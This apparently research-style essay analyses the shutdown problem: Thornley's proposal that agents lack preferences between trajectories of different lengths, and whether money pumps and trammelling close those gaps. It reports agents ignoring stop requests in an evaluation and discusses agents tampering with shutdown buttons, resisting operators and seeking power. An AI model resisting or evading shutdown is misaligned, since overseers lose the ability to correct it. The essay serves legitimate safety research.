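# Can an AI agent stay neutral about how long it runs? Trammelling and preference gaps between trajectories of different lengths

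## The shutdown problem and agents with no preference about how long they run

The shutdown problem is the problem of building an artificial agent that does its job but has no reason to resist being switched off. An artificial agent is an AI system that pursues goals by acting in the world. The people who run one will sometimes want to switch it off, perhaps because it is doing damage or because its goals have turned out to be wrong. But as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." An agent with almost any goal can do more for that goal while it is running, which gives it some reason to stop people from switching it off.

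Nate Soares and colleagues gave the problem its usual form in 2015, with a button that shuts the agent down as soon as a human presses it. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley says the agent should shut down when someone presses the button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the same conditions and recommends the same general kind of remedy. Competence matters because, if the only agent that shuts down is a useless one, some developer may well build a useful one that doesn't.

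Soares and colleagues wanted a broader property than this, which they called corrigibility. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a corrigible agent also refrains from deceiving its programmers, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thorstad's own version of the problem is narrower than Thornley's in that it drops the ban on causing shutdown, on the ground that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to switch it off.

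Current agents sometimes fail the first of Thornley's conditions. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took recordings of AI agents doing computing tasks, inserted a request to stop partway through, and gave the model under test a way to check that the request came from its authorised operator. Over 63,000 tests on seven current models, the rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for a single model on any of the three was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and it rose to 47.5% when the model had no way to check the request. In most of the benchmark failures, the agent simply kept working. In 18.5% of the failures on developer sessions, the model agreed to stop but then picked the command for postponing, which looks like clumsiness. The agents had no switch to tamper with, so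 these results are evidence about whether agents obey a request to stop, but provide little evidence about the second condition, which is the theory's main focus.

An agent with exactly the goals its users want it to have would shut down whenever they wanted, but Thornley doubts that developers can reliably create one. They may reward the wrong behaviour by mistake. Even with the right rewards, the agent may learn some other goal that happened to fit the training cases, and if it understands its situation, it may behave well in training to keep that goal. Training the agent to be strongly averse to touching the shutdown button has a similar problem, because the agent may learn to avoid the methods of tampering it met in training and later discover a new one. Thornley therefore looks for a pattern of preferences that would give the agent no motive to tamper even if its other goals were wrong.

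### Two ways to lack a preference

Thornley uses "preference" in a behavioural sense. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y. It lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. This definition doesn't depend on how the agent feels about X or whether it judges X to be better.

The agent may choose between actions, trajectories or lotteries. A trajectory is a complete possible course of the agent's operation, from start to shutdown. Its length is the time at which someone presses the shutdown button, and "never" also counts as a length. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories. An action yields a lottery when the agent can't be sure what will follow from it.

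Other writers mean something else by a missing preference. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell recall an imagined agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades one for the other. Thornley's agent doesn't favor what it already holds and would sometimes pick one and sometimes the other. The two readings lead to different behavior when the agent gets a series of offers, which is where Wentworth and Lorell expect incomplete preferences to lead to avoidable losses.

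Within his reading of "no preference", Thornley separates two cases. In the first, a person is offered two envelopes with three dollar bills in each and has no reason to pick either. If the left envelope gains a dollar, she will take it every time, and if it loses a dollar, she will take the right one. In the second, she is torn between a career as an accountant and one as a clown at given salaries, and she is still torn when the accountant's salary rises by a dollar.

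The envelopes are a case of indifference, and the careers are a case of what Thornley calls a preferential gap. He defines a sweetening of Y as anything the agent prefers to Y, and a souring of Y as anything it prefers Y to. An agent is indifferent between X and Y if it lacks a preference between them and *every* sweetening or souring of either one would produce a preference. It has a preferential gap if it lacks a preference and *some* sweetening or souring of either one would still leave it without a preference. An agent with no preferential gaps has complete preferences, meaning that for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

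Decision theory standardly assumes that agents have complete preferences. Thornley's simple theorem is meant to show that complete preferences are a problem for a shutdownable agent.

### Why complete preferences bring a preference about length

Suppose the agent's job is to make money. To be useful, it must prefer some trajectories to others of the same length, or it would pick among them at random. Let *l*₁ be a long trajectory in which it makes $1 and *l*₂ one of the same length in which it makes $2, and suppose the agent prefers *l*₂ to *l*₁. Let *s* be a shorter trajectory, in which someone presses the shutdown button earlier. Suppose also that the agent's preferences are complete. The proof then takes three steps.

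1. Suppose that the agent lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₁. It has no gaps, so it must be indifferent between them. But *l*₂ is a sweetening of *l*₁, and indifference does not survive any sweetening. The agent therefore prefers *l*₂ to *s*.
2. Suppose instead that it lacks a preference between *s* and *l*₂. Again it must be indifferent. This time *l*₁ is a souring of *l*₂, and indifference does not survive any souring either. The agent therefore prefers *s* to *l*₁.
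3. So the agent can lack a preference between *s* and at most one of the two long trajectories. With respect to the other, it has a preference about length.

The proof has no separate premise of transitivity (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Thornley builds the instances he needs into the definition of indifference, which is why the proof is so short.

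Adding two more long trajectories, *l*₃, in which the agent makes $3, and *l*₄, in which it makes $4, makes the problem worse. The agent can still be indifferent between *s* and at most one long trajectory, so it now has a preference in at least three of the four pairs. If it is indifferent between *s* and *l*₂, it prefers *l*₃ and *l*₄ to *s*, and prefers *s* to *l*₁. A useful agent will have many preferences between trajectories of the same length, so its neutrality about shutdown would be a coincidence that holds for one exact pairing and fails as soon as its prospects get slightly better or worse.

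The proof establishes that the agent has a preference, but not that it will tamper with the button. Thornley says that tampering "plausibly" follows. An agent that prefers some long trajectories to some short ones will sometimes have an incentive to make early shutdown less likely, and so to interfere with the button. An agent with the opposite preference will sometimes have an incentive to get itself shut down, for example by misbehaving on purpose. The second agent is still shutdownable, though probably less useful. Thornley notes, however, that Goldstein and Robinson have argued that such agents could be useful.

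Thorstad challenges this further step as it appears in a companion theorem of Thornley's. The theorem gets from preferences to behaviour by assuming, among other things, that the agent cares only about the lotteries that result from its choices, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad compares the agent to his dog, who would rather eat whatever he has found on a walk but drops it on request. The dog's preference given the request differs from his preference without it. An artificial agent's preferences might also depend on whether it has been asked to shut down. A human's request to shut down is evidence that continuing to run will have bad results, and an agent with some regard for human wishes would also see a difference between obeying a request and defying one.

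This doesn't refute the simple theorem, but it does affect how much the theorem matters. If training reliably produces agents that are like the dog, a preference for running longer may do little harm. Thornley argues for a safeguard in case training falls short of this, because he thinks developers may fail to instil regard for human wishes. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of full alignment and still heed an emphatic warning. They disagree mostly about what imperfectly trained agents will be like, which the theorem can't settle.

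### Gaps that no improvement can close

If completeness causes the trouble, the natural move is to give it up. Under Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, and it has a preferential gap between every two trajectories of different lengths. He first called the plan to train such agents the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, and the updated version of *The Shutdown Problem* renames it the POST-Agents Proposal.

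POST blocks the proof's step from a lack of preference to indifference. The POST-agent prefers *l*₂ to *l*₁, so it can still do its job, but it has no preference between *s* and either of them. An agent can have this combination of attitudes only if its preferences have gaps, so that it still lacks a preference after *l*₁ is sweetened into *l*₂. Thornley thinks such an agent gains nothing by its own standards from moving probability between short and long trajectories, so even a slight reason, such as the time or computing power that tampering would take, is enough for it to leave the button alone.

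A trajectory's length is the time until the shutdown button is pressed, whether or not the agent is damaged. An agent can therefore protect itself from damage and still be neutral about when the button is pressed. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent must cross a road, and someone is certain to press the button at the sixth timestep whatever the agent does. If the agent crosses at once, it has an even chance of getting a total utility of 5 or being hit by a car and getting 1, for an expected total of 3. If it waits for the traffic to clear, it gets 4 for certain. Every outcome has the same length, so the agent is free to prefer waiting.

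POST requires much more than the careers example can support. Someone torn between accountancy and clowning will stay torn if clowning pays an extra dollar, but she will choose it if it pays an extra billion. Her preference gap has a limit, and as far as the example shows, every human gap might have one. POST requires gaps with no limit. The agent must lack a preference between a short trajectory in which it makes almost nothing and a long one in which it makes a fortune, and the same must hold if the amounts are swapped. Thornley concedes this difference but isn't worried by it. He sees no reason why gaps, if they are possible at all, should have a maximum size, and he adds that experiments could test this. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks unlimited gaps are incoherent, but it gives little reason to expect a capable agent to have them without being trained to. Thornley plans to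 train agents to have them by rewarding them less for repeatedly choosing the same length, so that they learn to choose between lengths at random.

A longer run often gives an agent time to do more good, and Thorstad objects that an agent neutral about length will pass up such gains however large they become. Thornley accepts that ideally the agent would prefer a long and productive trajectory to an early shutdown, but he thinks this preference is too risky to train because it may generalise into resistance to shutdown.

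Even an agent that starts out with the right gaps might not keep them. One suspicion is that gaps come from ignorance, so that an agent which learned enough about its options would find that it preferred one of them. Thornley answers with ice cream: a person can know all there is to know about two very different flavours and still have no preference between them, even if one gets a little better. He also points out that developers could train POST in settings where the agent knows for certain which trajectory each action leads to. (Most choices outside such settings are between lotteries, and for those he adds a second principle, timestep dominance.)

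A more stubborn worry is about what repeated choice does to the gaps. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) studies agents that have gaps but plan ahead so that no series of trades leaves them with something worse than they could have had. Petersen uses "trammelling" for the process by which repeated or planned choice makes an agent act as if it had filled some of its gaps. The "Trammelling Concern" is that, in certain sequences of choices or over enough varied ones, these agents will come to behave as if their preferences were complete. Petersen argues that trammelling has limits. Thornley grants that the agents "get trammelled to some extent" and would eventually behave as if their preferences were complete if they faced a wide enough variety of choices. The simple theorem would then apply to them again, whatever preferences they began with. It therefore matters whether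 the gaps between trajectories of different lengths stay open as the agent goes on choosing. A gap that closed in favour of the longer trajectory would give the agent a motive to guard the button, and one that closed in favour of the shorter trajectory would give it a motive to press the button itself.

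## How a series of offers can close a gap between a shorter and a longer life

A money pump is a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time and that leaves it with something worse than it started with. Gustafsson (2022) gives a simple case in *Money-Pump Arguments*. You prefer C to A, B to C, and A to B. Starting with A, you trade it for C and then trade C for B. Someone then offers you A in exchange for B and a small sum, and you accept because you prefer A to B. You now have A again, but less money. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that rational agents must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness.

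People in AI safety use money-pump arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* points out that no theorem establishes this. Money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, which might well be false.

Agents with gaps face a milder kind of pump than the circular one. In the circular case, the agent prefers what it gets at every step, so its preferences force it into a loss. An agent with gaps has no preference at some steps, so it can decline those offers and loses only if it happens to accept them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen calls these pumps "non-forcing". He proves that nothing forces even a short-sighted agent with gaps into a loss, provided that it knows what its options lead to and its preferences contain no cycle like the one above. But a competent agent will want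 to avoid the losses that its preferences merely permit, and doing so limits its choices.

### A pump made of shutdown times

An agent can't finish a short life and then trade it for a long one, so a pump over trajectory length must consist of offers about when shutdown will happen, all made before the earliest shutdown time on offer. An agent could plausibly receive such offers. Thornley plans to train agents partly with pop-up messages, with the agent's answers affecting when it is shut down, and an office agent might get similar choices from a job queue.

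Suppose an operator will press an agent's shutdown button at either noon or midnight (own working). *S* is a run that ends at noon and gives the agent a utility of 5. *S*− also ends at noon but gives only 4. *L* ends at midnight and gives 20. The agent satisfies POST, so it prefers *S* to *S*− and has a preference gap between *L* and each of them. It starts with *S* at nine in the morning. At ten it can swap *S* for *L*, and if it does, it can swap *L* for *S*− at eleven.

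An agent that looks at each choice on its own has no preference at ten or at eleven. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it keeps *S* with probability 1/2 and ends with *L* or *S*− with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 each. So in a quarter of cases it trades a noon run worth 5 for a noon run worth 4.

Now let the agent compare whole plans. It can keep *S*, it can swap once and keep *L*, or it can swap twice and end with *S*−. Swapping twice is worse than keeping *S*, so the agent rules it out. It has no preference between the two plans that are left and may follow either. But if it does swap *S* for *L*, it will always keep *L* at eleven o'clock. Someone who saw only the choice at eleven, however many times, would conclude that the agent prefers the midnight run to *S*−. (Petersen denies that a gap has closed in such a case, because the agent was free at the outset to choose either *S* or *L*.)

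The sequence affects only the agent's choices between *L* and noon runs worth less than 5, so the agent hasn't acquired a general preference for midnight runs. If the offer at eleven were *S* again, or a noon run worth 6, the agent could accept, because it wouldn't end up with anything worse than it had given up.

The same reasoning applies when the agent starts with the longer run, *L*. Suppose it can swap *L* for *S*, and then *S* for *L*−, a midnight run worth 19. Ending with *L*− is worse than keeping *L*, so the agent rules out that plan. If it swaps *L* for *S*, it will then keep *S*, as if it preferred 5 units of utility by noon to 19 by midnight.

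A later offer can also improve on the schedule the agent started with. Suppose that the agent starts with *S*, may swap it for *L*, and may then swap *L* for *S*+, a noon run worth 6. The agent won't keep *S*, because *S*+ is better and within reach. It will always swap to *L*, the midnight schedule, at ten o'clock, and at eleven it may either keep *L* or swap it for *S*+. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example in *Why Not Subagents?*. If many vegetarians are offering to trade their sausage pizza for mushroom, a mushroom pizza is worth having even for people who don't much like it, though it loses this value as the time for trading runs out. Similarly, a midnight schedule can be worth having because the agent can trade it for a better noon run. If the agent instead starts with *L* and must swap to *S* to reach a better midnight run, it will always take the noon schedule first.

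### What the agent has to foresee or remember

The agent that tossed a coin at ten and again at eleven is *myopic*, meaning it judges each choice without regard to the others. It could have avoided *S*− with a little memory, by following the rule of never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. When it swaps *S* for *L*, it turns down *S*, so at eleven it refuses *S*− because *S*− is worse than *S*. The agent can follow this rule without foreseeing the offer of *S*−.

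Memory alone doesn't help when the later offer is an improvement. An agent that keeps *S* at ten has, as far as it knows, turned down only *L*. It breaks no rule, but it misses *S*+. To avoid this, it has to look ahead and see that the midnight schedule leads to a better noon run.

The standard way to look ahead is backward induction. A *sophisticated* agent works out what it would do at its last choice, treats that as settled, and reasons back to the present. In the original sequence this is enough. If the agent predicts that it would take *S*− at eleven, it keeps *S* at ten, and if it predicts that it would keep *L*, it may choose either. But preference gaps make the predictions arbitrary, which can do harm in a slightly larger problem (own working). Suppose the agent picks one of two schedulers, East or West, and then one of the two runs that scheduler offers. East offers *S*− or *L*,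 and West offers *S* or *L*−. The agent has a gap between the two runs at each scheduler, so it might predict that it would take *S*− at East and *L*− at West. It then has no preference between the schedulers and goes to either one. If it goes to East, it ends with 4 by noon when West offered 5, and if it goes to West, it ends with 19 by midnight when East offered 20.

Wlodek Rabinowicz developed a more careful version of backward induction for cases with ties. It splits the problem wherever there is a tie, solves it once for each way of settling the tie, and then compares the solutions. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves that even this doesn't guarantee that an agent with gaps will avoid losses, because backward induction compares options locally. At East the agent weighs *S*− against *L*, and that comparison leaves out *S*, which is at West and beats *S*−.

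Petersen's remedy is a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent may follow a plan only if no currently available plan beats it and no other plan that passes this test did better in the agent's earlier comparisons. At East, *S*− and *L* both pass the test, but only *L* was also unbeaten at the outset, when all four runs were available, so the agent takes *L*. At West it takes *S* over *L*− for the same reason. Petersen proves that backward induction with this rule always leads to an outcome that no available alternative beats. Within this single problem, the agent now acts as if it preferred the longer run at East and the shorter run at West.

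The problem is harder when the agent is unsure what will happen. Petersen also considers a planner that looks ahead afresh at each step and picks an acceptable plan, without using backward induction. His guarantee for this planner requires that the chance of an event never depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This condition is hard to meet for shutdown, because operators who can guess an agent's plans may press the button in response. The modified backward induction doesn't need this condition.

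A *resolute* agent chooses a plan at the start and carries it out, even if it would later prefer something else. Such an agent escapes all of these pumps almost by definition, since it never adopts a plan that is worse than another available plan. Thornley holds that an agent with preference gaps must be resolute to escape every pump, because sophisticated agents escape the one that runs from *S* to *L* to *S*− but not some others. Petersen's theorem conflicts with this claim if "sophisticated" includes agents that use his modified version of backward induction.

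I think much of this difference is a matter of labels, because the modified agent settles a tie at eleven o'clock by going back to a comparison it made at nine, which is already a little like resoluteness.

Petersen's agent never has to act against a preference it has at the time. In these examples a resolute agent doesn't have to either, because it only needs to stay with *L* when it has no preference between *L* and *S*−. Gustafsson devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* to the case against resolute choice, but his aim is to establish what rationality requires. Thornley is concerned with what trained agents will actually do, and an agent might be resolute simply because training made it so.

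Whichever rule the agent follows, it needs to remember what it has given up or foresee what it will be offered. Thornley plans to erase the agent's memory between training episodes, so the agent couldn't refuse an offer in one episode because of something it had turned down in an earlier one. A deployed agent that keeps notes for months would have a much longer record of the offers it had turned down.

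### Whether the pressure favours longer lives

In the noon and midnight examples, the order of the offers determines whether the agent favours the shorter or the longer run. The agent avoids a run if it has already turned down a better one of the same length. An environment that produces the original sequence and its mirror image equally often will push the agent towards the shorter run as often as towards the longer one.

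Real environments needn't be so even-handed, and switching schedules in them plausibly lowers the value of switching back. Suppose the agent moves from the noon schedule to the midnight schedule at ten o'clock and spends an hour on preparations that will help only in the evening (own working). By eleven, a return to noon is worth 4 instead of 5 because an hour has gone, so the offer of *S*− arises without anyone designing a pump. But an agent that moves from midnight to noon will drop its long preparations, and by eleven the midnight run may be worth 19 instead of 20. In both cases the agent sticks with the schedule it switched to, which looks more like inertia than a preference for long lives. It could still frustrate an operator who regrets offering the midnight schedule, since the agent will reliably decline to go back. Declining an offer is much less serious than tampering with a button,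 though, and Thornley relies on timestep dominance to rule out tampering.

An agent that runs longer also gets more offers. If offers come once an hour from nine o'clock, a run that ends at noon brings three and a run that ends at midnight brings fifteen. The extra twelve don't give a planning agent a reason to choose midnight over noon. An offer that arrives at five in the afternoon can improve only runs that are still going at five, so it can't lead to a better noon run or give the agent a reason to rule out the noon run it has. It may make the midnight run far more valuable, but under POST no improvement in a midnight run produces a preference for it over a noon run. The extra offers do create more occasions for gaps to close between the lengths that remain, and those gaps can close in either direction.

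According to a well-known argument, agents will in general try to keep their options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a version from Turner and colleagues, who imagine an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. They argue that agents tend to avoid states like permanent shutdown because such states foreclose options, and that what they call average-optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. The argument depends on the agent valuing what the extra options might bring, but options beyond noon give a POST-agent no motive to stay on.

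The number of options can still affect how long such an agent runs, depending on how it chooses among them. Suppose the agent can stop on any hour from ten in the morning to midnight, and picks one of these fifteen times at random at the start (own working). Twelve of them are after noon, so it runs past noon with probability 12/15, or 80%. If it instead tosses a coin each hour to decide whether to stop, it runs past noon only if it survives the tosses at ten, eleven and twelve, with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Repeated coin tosses favour short lives because a single toss can end the run. Thorstad describes a training measure that is highest when every possible length is equally likely. To maximise this measure here while choosing hour by hour, the agent would have to stop with probability 1/15 at ten, 1/14 at eleven, and so on. None of these figures reflects a preference about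 length, and making the noon run better or worse wouldn't change them.

An agent could also settle its choices in a way that favours longer lives. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* imagines one that uses its starting point as a tiebreaker. If it can trade A for B and then B for A+, it ends with A+ when it starts with A, but it stays with B when it starts with B. The commenter worries that an agent which starts with its shutdown button unpressed would pursue the best outcome in which the button stays unpressed, and would prevent people from pressing it if that were a step towards that outcome. Since agents start switched on, this tiebreaker would always favour staying on. Thornley's agents are supposed to choose at random between lengths, so the worry applies if training instead instils a habit of sticking with the starting state.

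Wentworth and Lorell also don't settle whether an agent would come to favour longer or shorter lives. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they describe an agent that reaches complete preferences by committing itself in advance, in order to gain across different circumstances. Which commitments benefit the agent depends on how often each kind of trade comes up, and they say they haven't established which preferences a system with many gaps would end up with. There is currently no general argument that a series of offers pushes agents towards longer lives. A developer would have to look at the offers a particular agent is likely to get and how it chooses when it has no preference.

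### How many gaps stay open

Thornley concedes that a wide enough variety of choices would make the agent behave as if its preferences were complete. For example, suppose there are five noon runs, worth 1 to 5, and five midnight runs, worth 16 to 20, and that a series of swaps puts all ten within reach (own working). A POST-agent that plans ahead will end with either the noon run worth 5 or the midnight run worth 20. So would an agent with complete preferences that was indifferent between those two runs and preferred both to the other eight. Along the way, the POST-agent would take the noon run worth 5 over a midnight run worth 16, and the midnight run worth 20 over a noon run worth 1.

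Thornley mentions two further reasons why preference gaps might not last. First, an agent can protect itself from pumps either by planning around its gaps or by filling them in, and developers would need some assurance that it will plan around them. Second, an agent usually has reason to protect its preferences, because its future self will then keep pursuing the same things, but it seems to have no such reason to protect a lack of preference.

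Petersen's results limit how far this process can go. He sorts options into comparability classes, where the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. For a POST-agent, each trajectory length is its own class. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* he proves that, however many choices the agent faces, its choice will stay arbitrary between at least as many options as there are classes. These are the best options in each class, so in the example they are the noon run worth 5 and the midnight run worth 20. The result holds even when new options take the agent by surprise, and if a surprise brings no new options, no gaps close. The proof assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive and that the agent's choices involve no chance events, and Petersen left the combination of surprise and chance for later work. The agent's preferences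 therefore never become complete in the strict sense, because it still has a gap between the two best runs, not indifference. But this guarantees little in practice, since with a thousand different noon runs and a thousand different midnight runs, the choice is only sure to stay open between one of each, and an agent deciding what to do about its shutdown button will seldom be comparing the best noon run it has come across with the best midnight run.

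## What counts as a gap having closed

An agent that has swapped a noon run worth 5 for a midnight run worth 20 will always refuse a noon run worth 4 afterwards. Sami Petersen thinks no preference gap has closed, because the agent was free at nine o'clock to keep the noon run. John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Why Not Subagents?*, challenged him in the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Wentworth cares about what the agent does once it is running, and at eleven o'clock he would see an agent that reliably chooses the longer run.

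### What the agent was free to choose

Petersen takes a distinction from the decision theorist Richard Bradley. An option is *permissible* if the agent's decision rule allows it, and *mandatory* if the rule allows nothing else. The option the agent *actually takes* may be permissible without being mandatory. Petersen coined the word "trammelling" and uses it to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of permissible options. He thinks this set doesn't shrink when an agent chooses between whole plans and then carries one out.

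His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, a bystander can predict where it will end up. But the mule hasn't come to prefer hay to water. It picked a plan arbitrarily, which is what its owner wanted, and is now carrying it out.

One way to test whether a gap is still open is to offer the agent the same options again. Suppose an agent can choose a midnight run worth 19, a midnight run worth 20 or a noon run worth 5 (own working, adapted from Petersen's example). It takes the noon run. If it preferred the noon run to the midnight run worth 20, it would choose the noon run again. If it had a gap between the two, it might take the midnight run worth 20 instead.

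Petersen grants that there are always several ways to explain a choice afterwards. The choice so far also fits an agent with complete preferences that is indifferent between the noon run worth 5 and the midnight run worth 20. He says it is harder to predict what the agent will choose. Suppose the next menu replaces the midnight run worth 19 with a noon run worth 6. The indifferent agent will certainly take the new noon run, because it prefers that run to the old noon run, which it ranks equally with the midnight run. An agent with a gap may still take the midnight run. A commenter agreed that allowing for gaps gives better predictions, but argued that if complete preferences can always explain the behaviour afterwards, developers might as well build an agent that has them. The second menu counts against this, because the indifferent agent would never take the midnight run there.

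Repeated offers can reveal an open gap, but they are weaker evidence that a gap has closed. An agent that takes the noon run nine times in ten has about a 35% chance of taking it ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰, own working). Petersen also allows that an agent might take the same permissible option every time, which is a preference by Thornley's behavioural definition. An agent that always takes the longer run out of habit could therefore have an open gap in Petersen's sense and a preference for longer runs in Thornley's.

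Experiments with people show how forced choices can hide a gap. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), Nielsen and Rigotti had people rank gambles for money and found that about 40% expressed incomplete preferences, though not often. When people had to choose, their answers showed more inconsistencies and reversals, which an observer could easily mistake for carelessness. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment that let people select several options from each menu, which is closer to asking what is permissible. Models with stable preferences, some of which allowed for indifference or gaps, explained the choices of nearly 60% of the subjects well. Developers could ask an AI agent for a similar list of acceptable options, but they would still have to check that it chooses accordingly.

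### The charge that trammelling happens at the start

Wentworth doubts that the difference between "mandatory" and "actually chosen" matters for shutdown. On his reading, Petersen's rule only moves the trammelling to time zero, because the agent somehow picks a permissible plan when it is switched on and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It might make sure that someone presses the button, or it might make sure that nobody does and prevent its operators from changing this.

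Wentworth argues that an agent can be trammelled even if nobody could have predicted which plan it would pick. Similarly, when an agent's preferences fill in gradually as it trades, nobody may know beforehand which complete preferences it will end up with, but it has still been trammelled. In terms of Petersen's example, the worry is that a mule that has set off towards the hay will kick when its owner tries to lead it to the water.

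Petersen answers that the agent's preferences are incomplete when it chooses, since it might choose differently if offered the same options again. That is a good reply to the claim that its preferences were complete all along, but it doesn't settle what the agent will do if an operator interferes with its plan.

Petersen's rule can require the defensive behaviour that Wentworth describes, but it doesn't always. Suppose the agent knows at nine o'clock that if it takes the midnight schedule, its operators will try at eleven to move the shutdown back to noon. It could stop them, but doing so would lower the value of its midnight run by 1, to 19 (own working). If the noon run is still worth 5 at eleven, the agent may give way or resist, because neither outcome is worse than another it could have had. But if the noon run has fallen to 4, giving way is worse than keeping the noon run from the start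 would have been. Under this rule alone, an agent that has taken the midnight schedule must then resist.

Petersen agrees that having several permissible options isn't enough to make an agent shutdownable. He relies on the other principles in Thornley's proposal, mainly timestep dominance, for the rest. In the thread, he says he hasn't yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it followed those principles as well as his own rule.

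### Whether the agent will pay to change length

Wentworth would rather judge the agent by its revealed preferences, those an observer can infer from its choices. In a follow-up post, *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he imagines offering the agent chances to spend resources on getting the button pressed or on preventing it. People want the agent to turn down both offers. But they also want it to spend resources on getting better outcomes both when the button is pressed and when it isn't, or it would be of little use.

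An agent that behaves like this must have a preference gap. Suppose it will pay to move from a midnight run worth 15 to one worth 20, but won't pay to move in either direction between a noon run and either of these midnight runs (own working, using Wentworth's argument). If its preferences were complete, its refusals would show that it was indifferent between the noon run and each midnight run, and therefore between the two midnight runs. But it will pay to move from one midnight run to the other, so its preferences can't be complete. Thornley's simple theorem instead assumes complete preferences and derives a preference about length.

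An agent may refuse a trade just because the gain is smaller than the payment, so the size of the payment matters. Suppose every switch costs 1, and an agent with complete preferences values the noon run at 19.25 and the two midnight runs at 18.5 and 20 (own working). Each midnight run differs from the noon run by only 0.75, so the agent refuses every switch between noon and midnight. It will still pay 1 to move from 18.5 to 20, because it gains 1.5. This agent passes the test without having a gap. If the midnight runs are worth 15 and 20 instead, no agent with complete preferences can pass, since no single value for the noon run is within 1 of both. The test therefore needs midnight runs that differ in value by more than twice the cost of a switch.

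Petersen broadly accepts the argument, which he restates as the claim that a useful agent can be shutdownable only if its preferences are incomplete. He also warns that a few choices reveal little about an agent's preferences. An agent that takes A when it could have had B may prefer A, be indifferent, or be unable to compare them. When the outcomes are uncertain, its choice also depends on its beliefs, so the observer has, as Petersen puts it, one equation in two unknowns. Wentworth replies that the behaviour people want from a shutdownable agent covers enough different offers that every set of preferences that fits it contains a gap.

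It remains uncertain whether a capable agent would keep behaving this way in a rich environment. Wentworth points out that the preferences a designer puts into a decision rule may differ from those the agent reveals by following it. The preferences put into the rule could have gaps when the revealed ones have none. In the post he is unsure whether Petersen's rule solves this problem. In a later comment he is "reasonably optimistic" that the problem can be overcome, but adds that changing the decision rule alone doesn't guarantee this.

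Petersen's test and Wentworth's can give different results for the same agent. Under POST, an agent with a gap between a noon run worth 5 and a midnight run worth 20 will also have a gap between the noon run and a midnight run worth 19. The gap alone doesn't prevent the agent from giving up 1 to switch from noon to midnight, and it may sometimes do so if it picks arbitrarily among permissible options.

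In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley gives a reason to expect otherwise. People tend to choose reliably when they have a preference and arbitrarily when they don't, and they tend to spend resources to get what they prefer. Thornley hypothesises that these dispositions will also occur together in artificial agents. If so, training an agent to choose at random between lengths would also make it unwilling to spend resources to get a different length. This claim is about how training generalises and doesn't follow from the definition of a gap.

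The hypothesis is harder to apply to an agent that has been trammelled into refusing the noon run worth 4. Thornley leaves open whether such an agent would also spend resources to get the midnight run. An agent that followed Petersen's rule exactly would spend them in the example where its operators try to move the shutdown back to noon, but a trained agent may have learned only to refuse bad offers.

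### Why permissible options matter for probabilities

Petersen's case for looking at permissibility rests on choices under uncertainty. An agent usually can't choose its shutdown time, but it can make one time more likely than another. Suppose that leaving the button alone gives an 80% chance of running until noon and a 20% chance of running until midnight, and that tampering with it reverses these chances (own working). If only the midnight run would be permissible in a direct choice between the two, the agent has a reason to tamper. If both would be permissible, Petersen argues, the agent doesn't mind which chances it gets.

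Wentworth asked why this should follow. For an agent with complete preferences, the answer is arithmetic. If two runs are both permissible, they have the same utility, say 10, and so does every mixture of them: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10, and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.

An agent with a gap has no single utility to put into this sum. Petersen instead represents the agent by the set of all coherent completions of its preferences, and the agent prefers one lottery to another only if every completion does. Some completions rank the midnight run higher and favour tampering, while others rank the noon run higher and oppose it, so the agent has no preference between the two lotteries. This result depends on both actions leading to the same two runs and differing only in the probabilities, so it does not cover an action that also improves one of the runs.

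So the agent has no reason either to tamper with the button or to leave it alone. To give it a reason not to tamper, Thornley relies on timestep dominance and the expectation that tampering will make the agent worse off in some way.

### Crossing a gap and coming back

Another commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raised a case in which the agent changes length twice. It starts with A, can trade A for B, and can then trade B for A+. It prefers A+ to A and has a preference gap between B and each of the other two. For example, A could be a midnight run worth 20, B a noon run worth 5 and A+ a midnight run worth 21 (own working).

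Petersen's rule excludes only keeping A, so the agent may end with either B or A+. One noon run and one midnight run are still permissible, so by his standard the gap is open and the agent has no reason to shift probability from one to the other.

The commenter instead focuses on the first trade, which the agent will always make because B leads to A+, even though it has no preference between A and B. Even if each trade costs 0.25, the agent can end with a midnight run worth 20.5, which is better than 20, so it must pay the first 0.25 to move its shutdown to noon.

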